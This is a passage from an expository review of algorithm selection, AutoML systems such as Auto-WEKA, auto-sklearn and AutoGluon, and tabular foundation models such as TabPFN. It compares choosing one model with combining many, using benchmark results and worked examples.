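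Transfer is difficult partly because an algorithm can perform differently on problems with similar features. *Improving Algorithm-Selection and Performance-Prediction via Learning Discriminating Training Samples* (2024) cites travelling-salesman instances with nearly matching features on which two algorithms perform very differently. It proposes using the record of a short trial run instead of landscape features, and reports better selection. However, the training data included other instances of every test function, so the gain may not extend to new functions.

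Another proposed remedy is to use larger and more varied training sets. *A Survey of Features Used for Representing Black-box Single-objective Continuous Optimization* (2024) recommends this, along with new features and training methods. Tanaka and colleagues doubt that variety is enough, because performance may correlate with irrelevant information even in a varied set. They suggest adding copies of training problems, altered so that the irrelevant information changes but the right choice stays the same. Making these copies requires knowing which information is irrelevant, and that depends on the optimizers in the portfolio.

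In *Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization*, Tanabe (2021) found that even within BBOB, whether a selector can beat the single best optimizer depends on the portfolio, the number of dimensions and how the data is split. Routers for language models have also had mixed results on unfamiliar tasks. In *You're Hired* (2026), only one of three learned selectors beat random choice in all four tests.

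### Refitting the same method in each domain

A method for building selectors is retrained on new data in each domain. In *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level*, Tornede, Gehring and colleagues (2021) fitted seven methods separately to each of 13 ASlib benchmarks. The table shows how much of the gap Sunny, Run2Survive, the 2011 version of SATzilla and whichever of the seven did worst each closed on six of the benchmarks. Run2Survive learns from runs that hit the time limit by using survival analysis, a branch of statistics for studies that end before every outcome is known.

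| Benchmark | SATzilla | Sunny | Run2Survive | Worst of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer set programming | 53% | 83% | 70% | 36% |
| Constraint problems, 2013 | 79% | 87% | 89% | 65% |
| Quantified formulas, 2011 | 85% | 78% | 79% | 64% |
| MaxSAT 2015, industrial | 61% | 76% | 66% | −6% |
| SAT 2012, industrial | 41% | 22% | 30% | −2% |
| SAT 2003–2016, industrial | 18% | 18% | 29% | 1% |

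Each of the three named methods comes first on two of the six benchmarks, and all three beat the single best solver on every one. Trained selectors have a far worse record against the single best solver after moving to a new set of problems. Performance depends more on the benchmark than on which of the three methods is used. All three do well on constraint problems and poorly on large collections of industrial SAT formulas.

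A method's original domain is only a rough guide to where it works best. SATzilla, designed for SAT, came first on quantified formulas and tied for second on the larger set of industrial SAT formulas. Sunny, originally for constraint problems, came first on answer set programming and industrial MaxSAT. In the 2015 selection competition, however, the winner ranked far higher on SAT than in other domains. AutoFolio accounts for such differences by searching for a suitable design in each domain.

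Refitting a selector requires a new set of solver runs for each domain, and even the smallest of the 13 benchmarks took 2,000 runs. The failure to transfer matters in practice because a selector that worked in a new domain without refitting would save nearly all of this work.

### Choosing which selector to trust

The best selector varies across benchmarks and across instances within a benchmark, so one could train a second selector to choose which one to use for each instance. Tornede and colleagues tried this, using each of the seven methods as the second selector.

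Choosing among selectors leaves less to gain than choosing among solvers. The baseline is now the best selector, which usually beats the single best solver by a wide margin. The best attainable result is also worse, because a second-level selector can only use solvers that some first-level selector picks. Suppose the only two selectors both choose solver A for an instance on which solver B is faster. Even an oracle over selectors would then run A. This restriction worsened the best attainable result by less than 1% on some benchmarks and by more than 85% in one extreme case. On most, the loss was under 10%, and there was still considerable room to improve on the best selector.

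The second-level selectors mostly failed to use it. They beat all seven ordinary selectors on only four of the 13 benchmarks, and the method that did so varied by benchmark. Tornede and colleagues suspect that the instance features contain too little information beyond what the ordinary selectors have already learned from them to show which selector is right.

Letting all seven selectors vote worked better. In one version, each selector ranks the solvers, and the solver with the lowest total rank runs. This closed a median of 73% of the gap, compared with 61% for the best individual selector, and the average improved by about six percentage points. The vote beat all seven selectors on six benchmarks, so its main advantage is consistency for a user who does not know in advance which selector will do best. Voting also adds little time, because the seven selectors only make predictions and only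 one solver runs.

Voting works only when the selectors make different mistakes. When the team instead trained ten copies of one selector on random resamples of the data, SATzilla and Sunny improved, but ISAC got worse. ISAC groups similar instances and uses the single best solver when a new instance is too far from every group. Resampling made its groups look tighter than they were, so most copies used that solver too often. Learning how to combine the seven selectors' predictions, instead of fixing a voting rule in advance, brought slight gains at best.

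These experiments support voting as part of a general recipe, but they don't show that judgment about selectors transfers between domains, because the team fitted new selectors at both levels for each benchmark. Every system also started with a fixed portfolio and ready-made features, which an agent in an unfamiliar domain may not have.

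## In automated machine learning, does choosing a method beat combining many?

In automated machine learning, or AutoML, software chooses, tunes and combines learning methods for a given dataset. Here each instance is a whole dataset, and the portfolio is a collection of learning methods. Combining several trained models has usually given more accurate predictions than choosing one, much as voting among selectors did in Tornede and colleagues' experiments. But these ensembles take much longer to make predictions, and their advantage can disappear when a system has only a minute to train. Nearly all the evidence comes from tables in which each row is a case and each column a property.

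### Choosing a method and its settings together

Most learning methods have hyperparameters, settings the user fixes before training, such as the number of trees in a random forest. Someone who compares methods at their default settings may reject one that would have performed best after tuning. *Auto-WEKA* (Thornton, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) therefore treated the choice of method and settings as a single problem, called CASH, for combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization.

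CASH measures error by cross-validation, holding back each of k parts of the data in turn. The task is to find the algorithm A and settings λ that

minimize (1/k) · [L₁(A, λ) + L₂(A, λ) + … + Lₖ(A, λ)]

where Lᵢ(A, λ) is the error on part i after A has trained on the other parts with settings λ.

Thornton and colleagues' system, Auto-WEKA, covers the 39 classification methods in WEKA, a free software package, and several ways of discarding uninformative columns. It treats the choice of method as one more hyperparameter, at the top of a hierarchy of 786 hyperparameters. Those further down matter only after certain choices above them, as the number of trees matters only if the method is a random forest. Even with at most ten values per hyperparameter, there are more than 10^47 combinations.

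Auto-WEKA can try only a tiny fraction of these, so it uses Bayesian optimization. After each trial, it updates a statistical model of how error depends on the settings, then tries the combination with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far. That combination's predicted error may be low or very uncertain. In the more successful of Auto-WEKA's two versions, every second trial is random in case the model is misleading, and the search can drop a poor combination after testing it on a single part of the data.

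Thornton and colleagues compared Auto-WEKA on 21 datasets with a random search through a grid of settings. Auto-WEKA had 120 hours of processor time per dataset, while the random search used 400 on average. Auto-WEKA achieved a lower cross-validation error on 20 datasets, but on fresh test data it did better on only 15, tied on three and did worse on three. On a dataset about credit risk in Germany, it reduced the cross-validation error from 22.45% to 19.59%, yet its test error was 28.33%, compared with 27.33% for the random search. Auto-WEKA had tried so many combinations that one happened to suit the validation data. This was less of a problem with more data. On each of the 11 largest datasets, one of the two versions of Auto-WEKA had the lowest test error.

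### Starting from experience

Auto-WEKA starts every search from scratch, while auto-sklearn, introduced in *Efficient and Robust Automated Machine Learning* by Feurer, Springenberg and colleagues, starts with settings that worked on similar datasets. In KDnuggets' *Contest Winner* (2016), auto-sklearn's developers describe a database of earlier searches on 140 datasets from OpenML, a public repository. *AMLB*, a comparison of AutoML systems by Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues (2022), describes a larger version with 208 datasets. Auto-sklearn computes 38 features of a new dataset, finds the 25 stored datasets with the most similar features, and tries the best pipeline known for each (a pipeline is a learning method plus the steps that prepare its data). Bayesian optimization then continues the search.

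Auto-sklearn uses past results cautiously, testing each suggestion on the new dataset before relying on it, whereas a SAT selector commits to the solver it predicts will be fastest. If results on similar datasets turn out to be a poor guide, auto-sklearn wastes some trials, but its search can still find something better.

Specially adapted versions of auto-sklearn won two AutoML competitions. Auto-sklearn 2 dropped the original's lookup of similar datasets. It starts every search with the same list of pipelines, which its developers compiled from results on hundreds of datasets. They changed much else at the same time, so one cannot tell from the new version's performance how useful the lookup was.

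Both versions also combine models as well as choosing among them. A search trains many models to find the best one, and auto-sklearn combines some of them into an ensemble instead of keeping only the best.

### Building an ensemble step by step

Auto-sklearn does this with a method from *Ensemble Selection from Libraries of Models* (Caruana et al., 2004), which used libraries of thousands of trained models. According to the documentation of AutoGluon, another AutoML system, the method starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds whichever model most improves the ensemble's performance on validation data. The same model can be added several times, which gives it more weight.

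Suppose three models predict the prices of three houses in the validation data, with these errors in thousands of dollars:

| | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +2 | +2 | 0 | 2.67 |
| Model B | +2 | +2 | +1 | 3.00 |
| Model C | −4 | −4 | +2 | 12.00 |

The ensemble averages its members' predictions, so its error on each house is the average of their errors. The next table gives the mean squared error that would result from adding each model at each step.

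| | Step 1: ensemble empty | Step 2: contains A | Step 3: contains A, C | Step 4: contains A, A, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add A | **2.67** | 2.67 | **0.15** | 0.25 |
| Add B | 3.00 | 2.75 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Add C | 12.00 | **1.00** | 3.26 | 1.00 |

The procedure starts with A, the best single model. It skips B, the second best, because B makes nearly the same errors as A. C is by far the worst model, but its errors on the first two houses go in the opposite direction from A's, so adding it reduces the ensemble's error to 1.00. Adding a second copy of A reduces the error to 0.15. No further addition helps, so the final ensemble gives A two thirds of the weight and C one third.

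A selector that stopped after step 1 would have an error of 2.67. An oracle would have the same error, because no model comes closer than 2 on the first two houses. The procedure chose the weights using the same three houses, so 0.15 underestimates the error on new houses. If C's errors on new houses went in the same direction as A's, adding C would make the predictions worse.

### Combining without a search

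AutoGluon trains a preset list of models instead of searching for pipelines or settings. Gijsbers and colleagues describe how it combines the models in three layers. The first layer has different kinds of models trained on the table. The second layer has the same kinds of models, but each also receives the first layer's predictions as extra columns, an approach known as stacking. The third layer applies Caruana et al.'s procedure to the second layer's predictions.

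Stacking can include a form of choosing. A model in the second layer receives both the original columns and the first layer's predictions, so it can learn to rely on one model for small houses and another for large ones. If time is limited, AutoGluon stops training early or skips some models. With more time, it retrains the same models on different splits of the data, which makes the stacking more reliable.

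### The AutoML Benchmark

Gijsbers and colleagues tested nine AutoML systems on 71 classification tasks, where the target is a category, and 33 regression tasks, where it is a number. They ran the systems with time limits of one hour and four hours on a machine with eight virtual processors. The results describe software from June 2023, and in some cases from September 2021, so they are not a current ranking.

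AutoGluon's most accurate mode had the best average rank in almost every comparison, but its lead over the runner-up was usually not statistically significant. Most of the other systems ranked close together. TPOT, which evolves pipelines by repeatedly varying the better ones, usually came last, ranking about the same as a random forest with one tuned setting. Giving the systems four hours instead of one improved most results only slightly.

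AutoGluon's lead grew on datasets with more than 8,237 rows. On the 32 classification tasks with at most 8,237 rows and 1,301 columns, the best systems performed similarly. On small tasks with two categories of about equal size, several other systems did better than AutoGluon.

Some systems failed to return predictions, most often because they ran out of memory or time on large datasets. On two small datasets, some systems split the data in a way that left rare categories out of one part. One mode of the MLJAR system produced 284 errors, almost all from three bugs. Gijsbers and colleagues scored every failed run as if the system had made the same prediction for every row. Leaving failures out would have favored systems that crashed on difficult tasks.

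The benchmark is weak evidence that combining methods beats choosing one. The systems also differ in their models, searches and data preparation, and several of AutoGluon's rivals, including auto-sklearn, build ensembles too. Gijsbers and colleagues say that perhaps the greatest limitation of their benchmark design is that they can't attribute results to particular design decisions in the systems.

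### The same models, chosen or combined

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test because it compares choosing among trained models with combining those same models. The researchers examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. The others included duplicates, very small datasets, artificial data, and images converted to tables.

They ran 16 kinds of model on the 51 datasets. For 14 of these, they tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives. They then compared three ways of using each kind: with its default settings, with the settings that did best in cross-validation, and as an ensemble built from the different settings using Caruana et al.'s procedure.

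Erickson and colleagues rated the results on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If two entries have ratings R₁ and R₂, then

probability that the first does better on a dataset = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

Two methods with equal Elo ratings have an even chance of winning against each other, and a 400-point lead gives the higher-rated method a 91% chance. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1000 by definition. Elo counts only wins and losses, so a narrow win counts as much as a wide one.

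The table shows the ratings of six kinds of model. RealMLP and TabM are neural networks, while LightGBM, CatBoost and XGBoost build decision trees one after another, with each tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The last two columns give the median time to predict 1,000 rows.

| | Default settings | Best settings | Ensemble of settings | Seconds, best settings | Seconds, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
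| RealMLP | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 | 0.49 | 10.26 |
| TabM | 1348 | 1455 | 1552 | 0.17 | 1.47 |
| LightGBM | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 | 0.33 | 2.64 |
| CatBoost | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| XGBoost | 1229 | 1409 | 1446 | 0.31 | 1.69 |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1150 | 1201 | 0.09 | 0.77 |

For all 14 kinds of model, combining settings produced a higher rating than choosing the best ones, but the gains varied. RealMLP gained 220 points, so its ensemble would beat its best single version on about 78% of datasets. CatBoost gained only 14 points, which corresponds to winning on 52% of datasets and is less than the uncertainty in its ratings. CatBoost ranked first when each model used its best settings, but three others overtook it when all of them used ensembles.

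Combining different kinds of model worked better still. Erickson and colleagues simulated an ensemble from their stored predictions. For each dataset, they used results from the other 50 to choose a list of 200 model settings, then ran 40 steps of ensemble selection on the dataset itself. The ensemble beat every individual model and AutoGluon, which some of the researchers help to develop. However, AutoGluon ran on ordinary processors, while some of the models available to the ensemble had run on graphics processors.

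The highest-rated models did not always receive the most weight in this ensemble. Erickson and colleagues think this is probably because the procedure favors models that do better on validation data than on test data. Another possible reason is that a weak model can be useful if it makes different errors from the rest, as Model C does in the house-price example.

Choosing the best entry for each dataset would have lowered error by an average of 6.4% compared with always using the RealMLP ensemble. This is the most that choosing among the entries could have gained, and some of it is probably luck. The RealMLP ensemble had the highest rating of any single kind of model because it was consistent, but it was the best entry on only one of the 51 datasets. A pretrained network rated 155 points lower was best on 11.

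### Why combining helps, and what it costs

For squared error, simple algebra explains when averaging works. On any set of cases,

error of the average = average error of the members − average squared distance of their predictions from the average

In the house-price example, the members A, A and C have an average error of 5.78. Their predictions differ from the ensemble's by an average squared distance of 5.63. Subtracting this disagreement term gives the ensemble's error, 0.15. The formula holds for any models, but the ensemble beats its best member only if the disagreement term is larger than the gap between the members' average error and the best member's error.

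Noise in the validation data can also lead to choosing the wrong model. Suppose one model is truly half a percentage point more accurate than another, and exactly one of the two is right on 10% of cases. With 1,000 validation cases, chance typically moves the measured difference by about one percentage point, so the worse model scores higher roughly three times in ten. Each such mistake lowers accuracy only slightly, but a search through hundreds of settings has many chances to pick one that scored well by luck. Averaging several good candidates reduces the dependence on any one of them. Ensemble selection is still affected by the noise, though, because it uses the same scores to choose members and weights.

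In TabArena, combining the versions of each model added almost no training time, because tuning had already trained them all. But the ensembles in the table above took 5 to 21 times as long to make predictions as the best settings alone. Gijsbers and colleagues likewise found that AutoGluon's most accurate mode was extremely slow at making predictions.

Tuning also took a long time. Training and tuning the RealMLP ensemble took about 6,565 seconds per 1,000 rows, while CatBoost with default settings took about 7 seconds and made predictions more than 100 times faster. The ratings imply that the ensemble would be more accurate on about 69% of datasets. That gain in accuracy may justify the extra time for a few important forecasts, but not for a website that has to score millions of visitors.

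### How comparisons go wrong

Unequal computing time can decide which system appears to win. Gijsbers and colleagues describe an earlier study that gave one system six hours and another one hour. They also left auto-sklearn 2 out of their main ranking because its developers had probably used many of the benchmark's datasets to prepare its list of pipelines.

Zhang and Zhao (2026) measured such effects in their own comparison, reported in *Winning by Peeking*. Their small program, Orcetra, searches at random for one good model. With a nominal limit of 60 seconds, Orcetra won on 57.1% of 513 datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6%, and FLAML, a system designed for short searches, on 10.9%. The rest were ties. Choosing one model therefore appeared to beat combining many by a wide margin.

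The comparison had two major defects. Orcetra scored every candidate on the test data and reported the best score, while its rivals chose models using only training data. Orcetra also ran for longer, a median of 120 seconds per dataset compared with 62 for AutoGluon, because it checked the time only between candidates and never stopped one partway through.

Zhang and Zhao corrected both defects and reran 143 of the datasets. Orcetra's share of wins on these fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and its remaining leads over AutoGluon and FLAML were not statistically significant. They also scored the same searches in two ways on 104 datasets to separate the causes. Choosing on test data instead of validation data raised the share of wins by 4.8 percentage points. They attribute most of the remaining drop to unequal computing time.

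Choosing on test data raised accuracy by an average of only 0.27 percentage points, and it made no difference on two thirds of the classification datasets. But Orcetra's median lead over its better rival in the original classification results was 0.10 points, so a small bias could decide many wins. A standard test put the probability of Orcetra's original lead over FLAML arising by chance at less than 1 in 10^45, but using many datasets did not correct for the defects, because the same ones affected all of them.

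A busy computer can distort results in the same way. When Zhang and Zhao repeated the regression tasks with a newer version of Orcetra, its wins rose from 70 to 91 out of 131, although it scored the same as before on 117 of the tasks. The machine was under a heavier load, so the systems that kept to the time limit completed fewer trials, while Orcetra ran longer.

After the corrections, Orcetra beat AutoGluon on 68 datasets and lost on 62, so a simple search for one model can roughly match an ensemble when both have about a minute. But AutoGluon was not at its best, because it ran in a medium-quality mode without one of its neural networks, and the strongest results for combining models come from systems given hours to train.

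### Every task is a table

The datasets in these benchmarks cover subjects as different as wine quality, corporate bankruptcy and superconductors, and the same system can handle them all without changes. Auto-sklearn uses results from one subject to start its search in another, which is more transfer than most of the trained selectors for SAT or black-box optimization achieved. But tabular prediction is still a single domain in the sense used for selectors, because every dataset has rows, columns and a target to predict, so the same features and learning methods apply to all of them.

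CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, is at the edge of that domain. Auto-WEKA treated each photograph as a row of 3,072 numbers. It beat the simpler ways of choosing among WEKA's methods but misclassified 62% of the test images, compared with 90% for random guessing. Skill in choosing or combining methods could not make up for a portfolio with none designed for images. Gijsbers and colleagues limited the number of image tasks because dedicated image networks handle them better, and Erickson and colleagues excluded them.

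The benchmarks also leave out many tabular datasets. Erickson and colleagues excluded datasets for which a random split into training and test data would be unrealistic, such as ones where a system should predict later records from earlier ones. Of the datasets that met all their other criteria, 68 failed this one and 51 passed. The AutoML Benchmark also excludes data that change over time. If conditions change, validation data from the past may lead a system to choose the wrong model, and may also produce the wrong weights for an ensemble.

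Auto-WEKA, auto-sklearn and AutoGluon also require a person to turn the problem into a table before they can start. That person decides what counts as a row, which columns to collect, what to predict and how to measure success. Language-model agents that write their own pipelines can do some of this work.

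## Can one pretrained model make selection unnecessary?

AutoML systems such as auto-sklearn and AutoGluon train many models on each new table, then choose among them or combine them. A tabular foundation model is instead a single network, pretrained on millions of other tables, that takes in the labeled rows of a new table and predicts the missing labels without further training. By September 2026, the strongest of these networks was more accurate than AutoGluon on the TabArena benchmark, so on many tables a user gains little by choosing a method. Conventional models still do better on very large tables and on some tables where the predictions concern new groups, such as patients at a hospital missing from the training data.

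### Pretraining on artificial tables

The best-known tabular foundation model is TabPFN. Researchers at the University of Freiburg invented it, and some of them later founded the company Prior Labs to develop it.

TabPFN learns from artificial tables, which a program can generate in unlimited numbers. For each table, the program draws a random diagram of causes and effects and gives each effect a random formula with some noise. It then picks some quantities in the diagram as columns and another as the target, and produces each row by running the diagram with fresh noise. The target may be an effect of some columns and a cause of others, and some causes are left out of the table. The program's random choices define a prior over tables. The prior in *TabPFN* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2022) favors simple diagrams.

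During pretraining, the program generates a table and hides some labels, and the network predicts each hidden label from its row and from the labeled rows. The network gives every possible label a probability, and training adjusts the network to reduce

penalty = −log(probability given to the true label)

Hollmann and colleagues trained the network on about 9.2 million tables, which took 20 hours on eight graphics processors. After that, the network stays fixed. A user enters a real table's labeled rows along with the rows to predict, and the network returns the predictions in one forward pass (a single calculation from input to output).

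### Why this amounts to averaging over explanations

Suppose the program produces only two kinds of table, and produces them equally often. Both have two columns, A and B, filled with coin flips of 0 or 1. Each label has a 90% probability of matching column A in the first kind and column B in the second.

A new table has three labeled rows, and A and B differ in all of them. The label matches A twice and B once. The first kind of table produces this pattern with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and the second with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. The first explanation is therefore nine times as likely, so it has a probability of 90% and the other has 10%. For a new row with A = 1 and B = 0, the probability that the label is 1 is

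0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

A selector would choose column A and give a probability of 90%. The average is less extreme because the second explanation could still be true.

The network never calculates these weights, but training pushes it toward the Bayesian answer because that answer minimizes its average penalty. Among all artificial tables with the same visible contents, the hidden label is 1 in 82% of cases. The network's average penalty on these tables is 0.471 if it answers 82%, the lowest possible, and 0.501 if it answers 90%.

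The general result comes from Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*. If the network is flexible enough, minimizing the average penalty makes it predict

p(y | x, D) = sum over all explanations φ of p(y | x, φ) · p(φ | D)

where D is the set of labeled rows, x is the new row, y is its label, and p(φ | D) is the probability of an explanation given the labeled rows. Hollmann and colleagues call this an "infinitely large ensemble" of ways the data could have arisen. It needs no cross-validation, because the weights of the explanations already reflect how well each one fits.

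Real networks only approximate this average, but they can come very close. Müller and colleagues tested theirs on Gaussian processes, a statistical method whose exact Bayesian predictions are easy to calculate, and the network's predictions were almost identical to the exact ones. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a similarly close match on a different statistical problem. Nobody can calculate the exact answer for TabPFN's much richer prior, so evidence that it works has to come from tests on real tables.

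The choice of method is now largely built into the prior. In the 2025 version of TabPFN, the formulas in the diagrams include small neural networks and decision trees, so the artificial tables contain patterns that each of these methods handles well. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect on simple curves. A straight-line fit failed on many of them, a conventional neural network did badly on steps, and CatBoost approximated smooth curves with steps. TabPFN fitted both smooth curves and steps. It still adapts to each table, but it learned how to do so during pretraining, so the user only needs to run a forward pass.

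### From small tables to the top of TabArena

The first TabPFN could handle at most 1,000 training rows and 100 numerical columns. On 18 small datasets, it roughly matched in less than a second what the best AutoML systems achieved in an hour. The 2025 version, TabPFNv2, raised the limits to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. With default settings, it needed an average of 2.8 seconds per classification dataset and beat AutoGluon 1.0, which was allowed four hours. On a scale where the best method on each dataset scores 1 and the worst scores 0, TabPFNv2 averaged 0.939 and AutoGluon 0.914.

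An ensemble of several TabPFNs with different settings did better still, at 0.971. Combining mattered more for regression, where Hollmann and colleagues needed the ensemble to beat AutoGluon. They also expected CatBoost or AutoGluon to do better on larger datasets and on regression problems with abrupt jumps. According to the release notes for AutoGluon's *Version 1.4.0*, the 2025 models TabPFNv2 and its rival TabICL did very well on the datasets they could handle, but a weighted ensemble of different kinds of model was significantly better than the previous state of the art.

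In May 2026, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* raised the limit to a million rows, with at most 200 columns at that size. Prior Labs reports that one forward pass was more accurate on TabArena than any other single kind of model, even when the others were tuned and ensembled. It won 56% of comparisons with AutoGluon 1.5, which had a four-hour limit. In AutoGluon's own comparison, which used one split of each dataset, the two were almost level, with Elo ratings of 1632 for TabPFN-3 and 1638 for AutoGluon 1.5.

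A variant called Thinking uses more computing time on each table. It won 69% of comparisons with AutoGluon 1.5 and took about a tenth of the time. Prior Labs says that Thinking uses no model other than TabPFN, but keeps the rest of the method secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its advantage comes from choosing among or combining versions of TabPFN. Even the standard model averages eight passes by default, each over a rearranged or transformed copy of the table, so "one forward pass" is a slight simplification.

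The latest version appeared in September 2026. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives these Elo ratings, separately calculated for each subset of TabArena:

| Subset of TabArena | TabPFN-3.5-Thinking | TabPFN-3.5 | AutoGluon 1.6, noncommercial | AutoGluon 1.6, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 51 datasets | 1910 | 1866 | 1786 | 1737 |
| 36 smallest, 500 to 10,000 training rows | 1824 | 1796 | 1734 | 1689 |
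| 15 largest, 10,000 to 100,000 training rows | 2494 | 2293 | 2097 | 2022 |
| 13 regression datasets | 2250 | 2103 | 2056 | 2002 |

TabPFN-3.5 leads AutoGluon's noncommercial mode by about 80 points, both on the 38 classification datasets and over all 51 datasets. That lead corresponds to winning about 61% of the time. The corresponding win rate is 76% on the 15 largest datasets but only 57% on the regression datasets. Most of these margins are uncertain. Over all 51 datasets, TabPFN-3.5's 95% range of about 1801 to 1953 overlaps AutoGluon's range of 1729 to 1883.

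The evidence for Thinking is stronger. It won 79% of direct comparisons with AutoGluon's noncommercial mode, although their Elo ratings imply only 67%. The figures differ because an Elo rating summarizes results against every opponent.

### AutoGluon is now an ensemble of foundation models

AutoGluon now relies on foundation models too, so these results don't show that one general model has beaten a collection of conventional ones. Version 1.5 already included TabPFNv2. The release notes for AutoGluon's *Version 1.6.0* list three foundation models in its extreme mode (Nori, TabICLv2 and TabDPT-Turbo) and one conventional model, a version of LightGBM with automatically constructed columns. The noncommercial mode adds TabPFN-3.

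AutoGluon's noncommercial mode, which combines TabPFN-3 with rival models, is rated 155 points higher than TabPFN-3 alone, so it would win about 71% of the time. Combining the models therefore produced a clear gain, though a newer TabPFN has overtaken the combination. Prior Labs' comparison does not show whether an ensemble containing TabPFN-3.5 would beat TabPFN-3.5 alone. It might, because Hollmann and colleagues found in 2022 that an earlier TabPFN's errors had little correlation with those of other methods, and combining methods helps most when their errors are weakly correlated.

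Google Research's TabFM also benefits from combining predictions. *Introducing TabFM* (Kong and Das, 2026) describes a network pretrained on hundreds of millions of artificial tables. One version predicts in a single pass, and a more accurate version takes a weighted combination of 32 predictions. Foundation models have made searching through conventional methods less useful, but the best systems still gain from averaging several predictions.

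AutoGluon has also dropped one form of selection. Version 1.4 chose a collection of models based on the size of the dataset, while version 1.5 uses the same collection for every dataset. According to the *Version 1.5.0* notes, the newer version is rated 60 points higher. Its developers also changed much else, so the fixed collection may not have caused the improvement, but it evidently didn't prevent it.

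TabArena's "improvability" score is the average reduction in error that an oracle over all the entries could still achieve:

| | All 51 datasets | 36 smallest | 15 largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5-Thinking | 4.8% | 6.4% | 0.9% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 7.0% | 9.0% | 2.1% |
| TabPFN-3 | 11.0% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Tuned RealMLP ensemble | 14.3% | 15.8% | 10.8% |

On the 15 largest datasets, even an oracle selector could lower the error of TabPFN-3.5-Thinking by less than 1%. A real selector would achieve only part of that gain and would have to run other models. The possible gain is larger on small datasets, though some of it is luck. Prior Labs points out that using relative differences also distorts the results. Two datasets on which the leading models are almost perfect account for most of the difference between TabPFN-3.5 and TabFM+, an enhanced version of TabFM, because tiny absolute differences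 there count as large relative ones.

Users also still have to choose between foundation models. TabPFN-3.5-Thinking was the best entry on about 14 of the 51 datasets, while TabFM and TabFM+ were each best on about eight. On the 36 smallest datasets, TabFM+ is rated slightly higher than the standard TabPFN-3.5 (1806 versus 1796).

### Who does the ranking

The figures for TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5 come from Prior Labs, which sells the models. Anyone can download the standard models and repeat the tests on TabArena's public datasets, but Thinking is available only through Prior Labs' commercial services.

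TabArena, the benchmark, and AutoGluon, the main competitor, are not fully independent of Prior Labs. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) discloses that two of TabArena's four maintainers work for Prior Labs and also maintain AutoGluon. A third helped create TabICLv2 and RealMLP. Prior Labs has also begun to fund AutoGluon's development alongside Amazon, according to the acknowledgments in AutoGluon's *Version 1.6.0*. These ties don't show that the rankings are wrong, and experts on each model can help ensure that it is run properly. But agreement between TabArena, AutoGluon and Prior Labs is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups.

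The result is less favorable in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, a comparison by Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, none of whom developed TabPFN. A high average rank on TabArena therefore does not guarantee an advantage in a particular field.

### Large and grouped tables

TabArena includes only datasets that suit a random split into training and test rows. Purucker and colleagues argue that the right split depends on the use. An investigator looking for fraud among past transactions can use a random split, but a bank that wants to block fraud as it happens needs test rows that come later than the training rows. Other uses require a grouped split, which keeps all rows from one hospital or country together and tests the model on groups it has not seen.

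Their benchmark, BeyondArena, covers all three situations. They examined 1,128 datasets, kept 142, and compared three foundation models with eight conventional ones. They tried up to 25 settings for the conventional models and combined the results, but ran the foundation models without tuning. The largest datasets had a million training rows.

The foundation models did best on small datasets and on those with random splits. On 50% of the datasets, at least one foundation model was significantly better than every conventional model, and on another 20%, at least one matched the best conventional model. Conventional models were clearly better on the remaining 42. RealMLP, a conventional neural network, benefited especially from tuning and combining.

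Foundation models also appeared weak at predicting the future and at handling tables with many columns, but many of those tables were very large. When the researchers considered all these properties together, only having more than 100,000 training rows and needing a grouped split were significantly associated with a worse rank for the best foundation model. Some of the result for large tables was an artifact, because two of the three foundation models did not run on them and received the scores of a default random forest instead. But TabICLv2 did run on them, as did TabPFN-3 in an additional test, and both fell far behind.

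In Prior Labs' own tests from May, by contrast, TabPFN-3 beat boosted trees that had been tuned for eight hours, on 13 datasets of up to a million rows. Both findings can be correct, because the datasets in Prior Labs' tests had at most 200 columns and the competitors did not include a tuned conventional neural network. Four of the ten people who wrote *Beyond IID* work for Prior Labs, which makes the paper's unfavorable result for the company's model more credible.

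BeyondArena suggests using a foundation model for tables with up to 100,000 rows and no new groups, and tuning conventional models for the rest. Users can apply this rule without training a selector, because they usually know how many rows they have and whether they need predictions for new groups. The rule still needs testing on other data, because the evidence for it comes from the same 142 datasets.

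Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 now ranks first overall on BeyondArena, in an evaluation that used fewer splits of the same 142 datasets. Tuned and combined conventional networks still have the highest ratings on grouped data, data split by time, and large tables, although by smaller margins than before. When large tables are excluded, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best conventional models on both grouped data and data split by time.

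The result for grouped data depends partly on a change to the test. BeyondArena normally deletes the column that identifies the group if labels vary within a group. Prior Labs restored this column for its own models and for TabFM. This change raised TabPFN-3.5 from sixth place to first on grouped datasets with up to 100,000 rows, and from ninth to fourth with large tables included.

Prior Labs defends the change by pointing out that conventional models can already use the groups during tuning, which tests them on groups they have not trained on, while foundation models have no tuning step. The argument is reasonable, and a user would normally have the group column. However, Prior Labs tested whether the column helped conventional models at their default settings only, and acknowledges that tuned versions might have benefited too. It is therefore less certain that TabPFN-3.5 has caught up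 on grouped data than that it leads on ordinary tables of moderate size.

### The prior and the no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems still apply to TabPFN. It does well on real tables because its prior, which comes from the program that generates its training tables, favors patterns that real tables tend to contain. If that program chose labels by flipping coins, the network would learn to give each label a probability of 50% every time. Müller and colleagues cite the theorems as the reason a learning method needs prior knowledge.

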